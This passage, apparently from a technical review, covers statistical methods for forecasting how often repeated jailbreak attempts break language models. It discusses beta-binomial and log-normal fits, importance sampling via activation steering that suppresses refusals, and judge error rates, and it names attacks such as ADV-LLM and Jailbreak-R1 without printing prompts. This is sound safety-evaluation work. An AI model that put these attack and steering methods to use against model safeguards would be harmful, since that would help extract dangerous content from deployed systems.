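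A request with no successes contributes P(0), the probability that all n attempts fail on a request drawn from the distribution. A run of 100 failures is therefore evidence that some values of p are small, but it doesn't imply that any are zero. Each request has its own n in the formula, so the number of attempts can differ between requests.

The fit needs few attempts per request. In simulations with 159 requests, α = 0.4 and β = 4, Feng and colleagues found that estimates from 50 attempts per request were nearly as precise as estimates from 1,000. Adding requests improves precision for longer than adding attempts per request, because the variance of the estimated α is inversely proportional to the number of requests. With 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The pattern was weaker in real data. With about 800 attempts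 in total, the mean forecast error was 3.0 percentage points for 10 attempts at each of 80 requests, 3.4 for 5 at each of 159, and 3.5 for 20 at each of 40.

### Spending more attempts on hard requests

Testers don't have to divide their attempts equally. At large N, an attacker will almost certainly break a request whether its p is 0.25 or 0.75, so measuring that p precisely is a waste. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for the plug-in estimator, the allocation with the lowest variance gives each request a number of attempts proportional to

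√(p · (1 − p)^(2N − 1))

A request should get the most attempts when its success probability per attempt, p, is 1/(2N), where N is the number of attempts in the attack budget being forecast. For N = 1,000, a request with p = 0.0005 should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.01.

Testers don't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. The beta-binomial fit remains valid under this rule because each choice depends only on earlier results. Regression doesn't work under this rule because it needs the same number of attempts at every request.

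Most of the evidence for the rule comes from simulations. With 64 requests, p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total, the typical error in forecasting ASR@1000 fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. The gains were larger when a few very hard requests sat among many easy ones. When most requests are hard, the rule changes little because it spreads attempts almost equally. On real data, the rule combined with the beta-binomial fit gave the most accurate forecasts of the methods that Kazdan and colleagues compared, but they say they could not easily isolate how much the rule contributed. In addition, the variance formula applies to the plug-in estimator, and they only conjecture that the same holds for the beta-binomial fit. The rule still seems a sensible default for a benchmark with many easy requests.

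### The anchored estimator

A fitted Beta distribution can miss even the success rates that the testers measured directly. Feng and colleagues therefore take only α from the fit and start the forecast from the observed ASR@n. Under a power law, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−α), so it shrinks by a factor of (n/N)^α between n and N attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

The formula does not contain β. If 60% of requests are broken within 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is 0.40 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, so the forecast success rate is 80%.

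The formula assumes that n is large enough for the power law to hold. For small n or large β, Feng and colleagues replace each number of attempts N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which removes most of the error in the approximation. When the number of attempts varies between requests, there may be no reliable ASR@n to start from, so in some of these cases they recommend the full Beta formula over the anchored one. Their forecasting software accepts unequal numbers of attempts and reports a confidence interval with each forecast.

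### Confidence intervals

Because the anchored forecast always rises with α, an interval for α gives an interval for ASR@N. Feng and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for α as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then put both ends into the formula. In the example above, an α between 0.2 and 0.4 gives an ASR@1000 between 75% and 84%.

An uncertainty of 0.1 is realistic. For α = 0.4 and β = 4, with 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, Feng and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the 95% interval extends about 0.1 either side of the estimate.

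This interval leaves out the error in ASR@n. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger pool, an observed ASR@100 of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The anchored formula halves that error at N = 1,000, to about ±4 points. Combining it with the uncertainty in α, treating the two errors as independent, widens the interval from 75–84% to roughly 74–86%. Bootstrapping covers both errors without that assumption. The tester resamples the benchmark's requests with replacement, repeats the fit and the forecast, and takes the spread of the results over several hundred repetitions.

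Intervals are much wider for the reverse calculation, which asks how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate τ. Solving the anchored formula for N gives

N = n · ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the same example, with a target of 95%, the calculated number of attempts is about 100,000 for α = 0.3, 18,000 for α = 0.4 and 3.3 million for α = 0.2. Feng and colleagues report good results for this calculation, such as a forecast of 466 attempts when the true number was 484. But those forecasts started from 200 measured attempts, so they extrapolated only a short distance.

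### Tests at 1,000 attempts

To test their forecasts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used three attacks, two models and two judges, for 12 combinations. The attacks were random text alterations, ADV-LLM, and Jailbreak-R1, a language model trained to rewrite requests. They then drew 100 of the attempts at each request, forecast ASR@1000 from those, and repeated this five times. The table gives the results for the judge released with HarmBench.

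| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1000 | Plug-in forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text alterations | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text alterations | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

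Over all 12 combinations, the anchored estimator had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in. The plug-in forecast is nearly the same as ASR@100, so its error is roughly the growth in success between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and almost any method that allows for further growth would do better.

Five of the combinations were also easy to forecast because their true ASR@1000 was above 98%. In the other seven, the anchored estimator was still clearly better, with a mean error of 2.3 points compared with 17.2 for the plug-in. In one case with even less data, 10 attempts per request, the anchored estimator forecast an ASR@50 of 93.05% and the plug-in forecast 70.6%. The actual value was 93.3%.

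However, nine of the 12 anchored forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues name this tendency as an open problem. The largest miss was for random text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini with a language model as the judge, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. The difference is 6 percentage points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests, 17.5%, was about one and a half times the true share of 11.4%. This tendency is a problem for someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because underestimating attack success makes the model look safer than it is.

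### A longer forecast

Biroli went further, fitting several laws to the results of 100 random variations of each of 400 requests and forecasting them for up to 10,000 variations. After that many attempts the unbroken share can be tiny, so Biroli measured errors in its base-10 logarithm. An error of 0.09 means the forecast share was wrong by a factor of 1.23, an error of 0.22 by a factor of 1.7, and an error of 0.29 by a factor of nearly 2.

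The table gives the mean errors beyond 100 attempts for two sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and three ways of deciding whether a response is harmful.

| Model | Judge | Log-normal law | Beta law | Power-law regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| 3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 3B | both must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 7B | Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
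| 7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 7B | both must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The log-normal law had the smallest error in every row. It also did better when Biroli fitted each law to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half. Under the two stricter ways of judging, the errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for the log-normal law and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. The Beta law had no consistent advantage over regression on the larger model.

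Biroli's result may also explain why Feng and colleagues' forecasts were usually too low. If the local exponent keeps rising with N, as the log-normal law predicts, an α estimated from the first 100 attempts is too small for the next 900. The fitted curve would then flatten too early and overestimate how many requests remain unbroken.

The comparison is stronger evidence about the shape of the curve than about how few responses testers need to forecast it. Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 responses per request to forecast the outcome of 10,000 attempts. Responses to the same variation tend to agree, but for a typical request on the smaller model, the 30,000 responses were still as informative as roughly 900 independent attempts. Nobody has yet shown that the log-normal law keeps its advantage with only 100 responses per request, so it seems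 wise to fit both laws and treat the gap between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

Discarding requests with few or no successes is also a mistake. A request with no successes probably has a small p, and leaving it out makes the model look easier to attack than it is. An earlier version of Biroli's log-normal fit left out requests with fewer than three successes because they were too hard to fit individually. A later version fits all requests together, and its forecast errors were lower in all six rows, for example 0.09 instead of 0.21 for the larger model with Granite Guardian. Keeping the hard requests can be only part of the reason, since the joint fit also removes the noise from estimating each request separately. The error also fell, from 0.12 to 0.09, for the smaller model with Granite Guardian, where the earlier version had left out no requests.

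### Requests that never succeed

Neither the Beta nor the log-normal law allows for requests with p = 0. If a benchmark contains some, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, the forecast will eventually be too high. Kazdan and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which half of the requests had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. The true ASR@N levels off at 50%, but their forecasts were too high when they spread attempts equally, and improved only slowly as the number of attempts grew. When they concentrated attempts on the requests that had no successes yet, the forecast quickly reached the right value.

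Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. If a share s of requests has p = 0 and the rest follow a Beta distribution, ASR@N is (1 − s) times the value for the Beta distribution alone, but s is difficult to estimate.

A direct way to check the forecast is to make more attempts at the unbroken requests. Under Beta(0.4, 4), about 42 of 159 requests should remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and about 25 of those 42 should break within the next 900. If only two or three break, the distribution has too little weight at tiny values of p, and a model with a share of unbreakable requests will probably forecast better. A forecast at N = 10,000 is practically the same whether p for those requests is exactly zero or one in a hundred million.

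### Distributions with the wrong shape

A benchmark may mix groups of requests that a model treats very differently. In an additional test on 200 HarmBench requests, Biroli found that the average difficulty varied between the benchmark's six subject categories when Granite Guardian was the judge. The typical p in the easiest category was about three times that in the hardest. A single log-normal distribution could still describe this mild mixture, but a stronger mixture can produce a distribution with two peaks.

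A Beta distribution can fit some of these. When α and β are both below 1, it has peaks at 0 and 1, the shape Feng and colleagues found for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. But it can't represent a peak near zero together with another at, say, p = 0.3.

They checked the shape of each fitted distribution by simulating success counts from it and comparing them with the real counts, combined with a chi-squared test. Nine of the 12 combinations passed. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. They conclude that the forecasts are robust even when the fit fails, but their results give some reason for doubt, although three cases are too few to be sure. The mean forecast error was 2.9 points for the three combinations that did not pass, which include the largest error, and 1.2 points for the nine that did.

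Passing the test is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. Two distributions that agree for p above 0.01 and differ below it will produce similar counts from 100 attempts, but their forecasts for 10,000 attempts can differ widely because those depend on the requests with the smallest p. Testing the forecast on held-out data is more useful. A tester with 100 attempts per request can fit the distribution to 10 of them, forecast ASR@100, and compare the forecast with the measured value. If the forecast is clearly wrong over this tenfold range, it is unlikely to do better over the next one. If the subject categories differ a lot, fitting each one separately may help, though each fit then has fewer requests.

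### Attempts that are copies of each other

All of these estimators assume that every recorded attempt is a new draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their test violated this assumption. They had sent the same query 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer processes queries in batches, so the 100 draws amounted to one attempt and 99 near-copies.

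The mistake was hard to notice because every stored response was genuine. The formula for counting subsets is correct for any set of stored draws, but its result describes an attacker with N attempts only if the draws are different attempts. Copies also distort a forecast predictably. If all 100 responses to a request are the same, the request has either 0 or 100 successes, so the data look like the concentrated system, on which further attempts never help. The fitted α will be close to zero, and the forecast will barely rise with N.

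Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole experiment. As a simple check, they now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of draws, then taking the median over requests. In their main results after the fix, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

A low value should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't always mean something is wrong. A defence that blocks a query typically returns a standard refusal, so a hundred different queries can all get the same response if they are blocked. Counting distinct queries as well helps to tell these cases apart. A high value doesn't prove independence either, since two responses that differ by one word count as distinct.

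### Attempts with related outcomes

Attempts can be distinct and still tend to succeed or fail together. The commonest cause is probably sampling several responses to each variation of a request, since some variations work much better than others. If a tester samples m responses per variation and the correlation between responses to the same variation is r, a standard result from survey statistics says that the total number of responses is worth

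(total number of responses) / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent attempts for estimating p. For a typical request on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Biroli's fitted values imply an r of about 0.11. With 300 responses per variation, the divisor is about 33, which is how 30,000 responses shrink to roughly 900 independent attempts.

Treating such responses as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow and can also bias the forecast. A request may get many successes because one of its few variations happened to work well, and this luck will appear in the beta-binomial fit as a real difference between requests. The fitted distribution of p is then wider than the true one, so α comes out too low and the forecast grows too slowly.

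A tester can check for this by grouping the attempts at each request by variation and measuring how much the number of successes varies between groups. If the attempts are independent, the variance of these counts within a request should be about m · p · (1 − p). With 10 responses per variation and an r of 0.11, it would be about twice that. The tester can fix the problem by using a new variation for every attempt, or by fitting a model that treats variations and responses separately, as Biroli does.

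Outcomes can also depend on when an attempt took place. A provider may update the model during the test, or start blocking the tester's account after too many harmful requests. Comparing success rates between the first and second half of the attempts will reveal a large change. A smaller one may show up in runs of 10 consecutive attempts. If order doesn't matter, the share of these runs that contain a success should agree with the ASR@10 from the formula for counting subsets, which averages over all possible selections of 10 attempts. A lower share means that neighbouring attempts tend to have the same outcome.

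No shuffling or regrouping of the data can correct for an adaptive attacker, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method.

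## Measuring success probabilities too small to see

A forecast for 10,000 attempts depends mostly on requests whose success probability is around one in 10,000. Testers who make 100 attempts at such a request will record no successes 99% of the time, so the fitting methods have to infer these small probabilities from the pattern across easier requests. The alternative is to measure each request's probability directly, but plain sampling usually takes too much compute. Other methods take less, but the best-tested one needs access to the model's internals and, like plain sampling, a judge that makes very few mistakes.

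### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester sends one query n times and gets no harmful response. If each response is harmful with probability q, a record this clean has probability (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − q)^n = 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 1,000 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on q is about 0.3%.

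If all n of a tester's attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on q, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is about 3/n. This bound gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If q is 3/n, an attacker who also makes n attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, a tester needs nearly 60 times N attempts, all of them failures. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that is about 580,000.

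The same bound holds for p if each attempt uses a fresh query from the attack distribution. Pooling requests tightens the bound only on the mean p. If 100 attempts at each of 159 requests all fail, the bound on the mean p is below 0.02%, but the bound for each request is still 3%.

When there are some successes, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success probability q is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k successes in n attempts, its lower end is the q at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the q at which k or fewer would. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever q and n are. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare events and gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes.

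| Successes in 10,000 attempts | Estimate of q | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.00037 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 to 0.00056 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 to 0.012 |

With no successes, the upper end of the interval is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above it. Angell and colleagues use the case of 10 successes to show how rough their benchmark is, but they misprint the upper end of the interval as 0.00018, which is below the estimate.

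A single success in 10,000 attempts leaves q uncertain by a factor of more than 200. The standard error of k/n is √(q(1 − q)/n), so the relative error is about 1/√(nq) when q is small. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected successes, or a million responses to one query when q = 0.0001.

Forecasting an attack doesn't require that much precision, but a threefold error in q still matters. An estimate of q = 0.0001 implies a 63% chance that an attacker succeeds within 10,000 attempts. The actual chance is 28% if the true value is three times smaller, and 95% if it is three times larger.

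### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling, an old technique for rare events, gets around the shortage of successes by drawing responses from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Write T(x) for the probability that the target model answers the query with response x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. Then q is the sum of T(x) · h(x) over all possible responses. Now take a second model, the proposal, which gives response x with probability U(x). Multiplying and dividing by U(x) changes nothing:

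q = Σ T(x) · h(x) = Σ U(x) · (T(x)/U(x)) · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. A tester can therefore draw R responses from it and calculate

q ≈ (1/R) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), where w(x) = T(x)/U(x)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The tester can compute this product under both models and divide the target's by the proposal's. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

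In an idealised case, the target gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001. The proposal does so with probability 0.5, and its harmful responses occur in the same relative proportions as the target's. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 500 responses from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, with a relative error of 4.5%. Plain sampling from the target would need about five million responses to reach the same relative error.

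The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in proportion to their probability under the target, so that every weight equalled q. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the aim is to get close. Real proposals fall far short because their weights vary. Small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long response. If the target is on average 5% less likely than the proposal to pick each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 0.006, and another response of the same length may have a weight hundreds of times larger. A few responses can then dominate the average.

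Angell and colleagues build their proposals by altering the target model's internal activations as it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. They can adjust the strength of this alteration. A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more uneven. Two other settings keep the proposal closer to the target. One blends the proposal's token probabilities with the target's. The other switches to the unaltered target after the first few tokens, so the rest of the response adds no variation to the weights.

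To choose the settings, the researchers generate responses under many random combinations and keep the harmful ones, weighted by how likely the target is to produce them. They then pick the combination that gives those responses the highest probability. This takes no new sampling, because they only score existing responses under each combination. They use a tenth of their queries for this step and apply the chosen settings to all the queries.

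They tested the method on the same 313 plain harmful queries and five open-weight models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. With 1,000 responses per query from the proposal, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 plain samples would include a success only 5% of the time. The method also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour on ordinary queries, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was larger for the rarer of the two.

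The savings are real, but the benchmark is rough. At q = 0.0001, the 10,000 plain samples contain one success on average, so matching them only shows that an estimate is within a factor of a few of the true value. Angell and colleagues also left out every query with no successes among the plain samples, which was 82% of queries on Olmo-3-7B. The comparison for that model therefore excludes the safest queries, for which a more efficient method would be most useful.

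Leaving out queries whose plain estimate is zero also distorts the comparison. A query with q = 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10,000 samples. If it gets one, it enters the comparison with a plain estimate of at least 0.0001, which is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance-sampling estimate looks too low by the same factor. Some of the scatter among the rarest queries probably comes from this error in the benchmark.

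A separate test avoids this problem. For each query in a subset of 100, the researchers took the rewording that importance sampling had rated most dangerous and drew 100 plain samples from each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these rewordings produced a harmful response, compared with 11% of the original queries. On Phi-4, the figures were 31% and 5%. The estimates evidently pick out dangerous queries well, but this test provides little evidence about their accuracy for low probabilities.

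### When the proposal misses a way of failing

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is that it can return an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose the target model can fail in two ways. It complies outright with probability 0.00001, and with probability 0.0001 it opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful information. A proposal designed to refuse less might comply half the time but produce the refuse-then-answer response once in ten million samples.

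A sample of 500 responses will then contain about 250 cases of open compliance and almost certainly none of the other kind. The estimate will be close to 0.00001, but the true value is 0.00011. If the compliant responses have similar weights, the calculated error will be about 5%, even though the estimate is too low by a factor of 11.

The method is still unbiased in this example because the errors cancel when averaged over all possible runs. But a tester who does one run will nearly always get the low estimate. About one run in 20,000 will include a refuse-then-answer response with a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 2, an impossible value for a probability.

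No check on the sample can fully rule out a failure that the proposal misses. The weights of all responses, harmful or not, should average 1, and an average far from 1 means that the proposal covers the target badly. But missing a group of responses with a total probability of 0.0001 would hardly change that average. Drawing a tenth of the responses from the target itself keeps every weight below 10, which prevents absurdly high estimates, but those 50 responses would rarely include the missing failure either. Building several proposals in different ways is probably more useful. If their estimates differ by more than their errors can explain, the higher one is usually more reliable, because missing a failure lowers an estimate.

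Extremely low estimates need particular caution. For one query, Angell and colleagues report a q of five in a trillion on Phi-4 and exactly zero on Qwen2.5-7B. One rewording of that query had an estimated q of 0.0015 on Phi-4, and a different rewording had an estimated q of 0.14 on Qwen2.5-7B. The original wording may be that much safer, but a proposal that missed the relevant failures would give the same numbers, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could distinguish these two explanations.

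The method also requires the model's weights, since the tester has to alter its internal activations. Outside testers of a closed model generally don't have them. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the ability to start a response with chosen text and to read the model's output probabilities. Each estimate also covers only one query, so estimating p takes many estimates.

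### Other ways to reach a rare probability

Jones and colleagues avoid sampling in most of their experiments by computing the probability that the model gives one specific harmful output, word for word. This takes a single pass through the model per query, however small the probability is. The result is only a lower bound on q, because a model can give the same harmful information in many other wordings. Two equally dangerous queries can also get very different values if one leads the model toward a different phrasing. The researchers acknowledge that the proxy may not reflect the real chance of a useful answer, and that repeated sampling is closer to what they want to measure. They also use the probability of one key word, given the output before it. This gives larger values but assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

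Another option is to search for rare responses step by step. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain sampling, in which each response is a modified version of the one before. The algorithm cuts the current response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours more extreme scores. Because the tester knows exactly how strong this bias is, they can reweight the samples to recover probabilities under the original model.

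They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. Plain sampling and the Markov chain method each generated about 400 million tokens. The Markov chain method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. But doubling the length of the chains changed some of its estimates in the far tail by nearly their own size, so the far-tail estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

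The basic version needs only the model's responses, not its weights, which makes it attractive to outside testers. But the model must be able to continue a response from the middle, and not every provider allows that. The larger obstacle for jailbreak testing is that the algorithm needs a score that varies smoothly, as readability does, to tell whether a change brought it closer to the rare event. A judge that returns 0 for nearly every response doesn't provide that information. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smooth substitute that tracks the property of interest, but they have not tested one for harm.

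Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951, also relies on a graded score. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might take six stages, each of which one in ten samples passes. The algorithm draws a set of inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, copies and randomly varies these until the set is full again, and repeats. The probability that the score s reaches the final level L₆ is then

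P(s ≥ L₆) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L₆ | s ≥ L₅)

and each factor is large enough to estimate from an ordinary sample.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. One of their tests used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 172 safety properties, each of which some input was known to violate. Splitting found a violation of every property. Plain sampling with ten billion samples missed the eight rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. They also warn that the method may not suit settings with a deliberate adversary, because a dangerous input can exist even when the probability of sampling it by chance is practically zero.

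Early work on language models likewise estimated how often random inputs trigger a failure, rather than how often one query does. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular token would be the top choice of transformers with one to four layers on random text. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they knew from running more than four billion inputs, and gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling over inputs did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail did less well but still beat plain sampling.

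Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can supply the proposal for importance sampling over inputs, provided the tester can compute how likely each input is under both the proposal and the original distribution. A library of attacks could in principle help to estimate how often ordinary users will cause the same failure by accident. But if the search finds no input that triggers the failure, the estimate is zero. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. They therefore remained interested in extrapolating from activations, even though it did worse in their tests.

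Their comparison also favored importance sampling more than a practical test would. Their error measure is undefined for estimates of exactly zero, which were common, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the true probabilities aren't available in practice. When they reran the comparison with an error measure that can handle zeros, the estimates from importance sampling over inputs often collapsed to zero on the rarest tokens.

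Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, where small random changes are easier to make than in text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting scored better than the older activation method on two models and tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method scored better because its estimates tend to be too high. The second way of scoring is arguably the right one for a release decision, since an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model. These results cover only single tokens from tiny models, so they show how the estimators fail but not how well they would estimate the probability of harmful answers from a chatbot.

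### The judge's error rate sets a floor

Plain sampling and importance sampling both rely on a judge's verdict for each response, and no amount of sampling removes the judge's errors. If the judge catches a share c of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share ε of safe ones, the rate it reports is

measured rate = c · q + ε · (1 − q)

When a query's true success probability q is far below the judge's false-positive rate ε, the measured rate is close to ε and contains almost no information about q. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag at least one success in 1,000 attempts for about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful response. For a query with q = 0.0001, the measured rate would be about 0.0011 even if the judge caught every harmful response. That is eleven times the true value, and a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

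A tester who knew ε and c could solve the equation for q, but would need to know ε to a precision much finer than q. The 3/n rule applies to judges too. To show that ε is below 0.0001, the tester would have to check about 30,000 safe responses and find that the judge flagged none. Reading only the flagged responses, as Hughes and colleagues did in their best-of-N tests, takes less work. With ε = 0.001, the judge would falsely flag about ten of every 10,000 safe responses, and for ASR@N the reader can stop at the first response that is truly harmful.

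Importance sampling makes a single grading error more damaging. In the idealised example, the proposal refuses half the time and the target refuses almost always, so a refusal has a weight of about 2, while a harmful response has a weight of 0.0002. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful among 500 responses adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true value of q. Testers who use this method should read the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

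Biroli's blind check of 500 responses is the most detailed evidence on how often judges err at this scale. Granite Guardian and the HarmBench judge had both scored all roughly four million responses in that test of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Biroli counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful and set aside 37 unclear cases.

| Verdicts of the two judges | Responses in the test | Harmful according to the audit |
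|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite Guardian, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite Guardian, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only the HarmBench judge | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighting these counts by group size gives the precision figures mentioned earlier. Of the responses Granite Guardian flagged, 14% were truly harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge (70% to 86%). The HarmBench judge is more precise partly because it flags so few responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, the HarmBench judge caught 30% and Granite Guardian 85%. Requiring both to agree raises precision to 88%, but by the audit's figures it keeps only about 15% of those harmful responses.

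The false-positive rate also varies between requests, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. When Biroli added a uniform rate to the statistical model, the best-fit rate for Granite Guardian was about 0.3% on this model and 0.01% on the 7-billion-parameter version. The rate on the 20 hardest requests was about 1.4%, so subtracting 0.3% would leave most of the error on those requests, which determine the forecast at large N.

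Missed harm may be the larger problem. Three harmful responses out of 96 implies about 120,000 among the 3.8 million that neither judge flagged, roughly four times as many as the audit implies among all the flagged ones. The 95% interval is wide, from about 40,000 to 340,000, and it assumes that the human labels are correct. A person who mislabels 3% of safe responses as harmful would also report about three cases in 96, even if none were harmful. Reading flagged responses can remove false positives, but finding rare misses among millions of unflagged responses is another rare-event problem, and human readers can't reliably measure a miss rate below their own error rate.

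## What extreme value theory says about the largest of many draws

Even a perfect measurement of q covers only one query, and the most dangerous query that users will send is probably not in the test, so developers have to forecast its q. Engineers have long had a similar problem with floods. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that has to last 100 years where there are only ten years of sea-level records. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for this kind of extrapolation. It limits the forms that the far tail of a distribution can take, but it helps much less in deciding how far beyond the data a forecast can go.

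### Two limit theorems

The largest of M independent draws is no higher than t with probability F(t)^M, where F(t) is the probability that a single draw is no higher than t. The formula is exact, but a small error in F(t) can change the result greatly. With M = 10,000, that probability is 37% if F(t) is 0.9999 and 90% if F(t) is 0.99999, and a few hundred draws are too few to distinguish those two values of F(t).

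The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem gets around the need to know F. Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member*, worked out the possible limits, and Gnedenko completed the argument in 1943. The largest draw tends to rise with M, so the theorem concerns a rescaled maximum: subtract one constant from the largest draw and divide by another, where both constants may depend on M. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum approaches a limit as M grows, and the limit is not a single fixed value, it must be a generalised extreme value distribution:

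G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

for all z that make the square bracket positive. Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution.

Few limits are possible because the largest of 10,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima, each from 1,000 draws. If both kinds of maximum are close to the limit, the largest of ten draws from the limiting distribution must follow that same distribution, apart from a change in location and scale. Only the generalised extreme value distributions have this property. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists, and for some distributions, such as Poisson counts, no rescaling produces one.

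The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, concerns every draw above a high threshold u instead of only the largest. Under the same condition as before, the excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σᵤ) when ξ = 0. Coles derives this from the first theorem in a few steps. For large M, F(z)^M is close to G(z). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log F(z) is close to −(1 − F(z)) when F(z) is near 1, gives

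1 − F(z) ≈ (1/M) · [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing the value at u + y by the value at u cancels M and leaves the Pareto formula, with the same ξ and with σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ).

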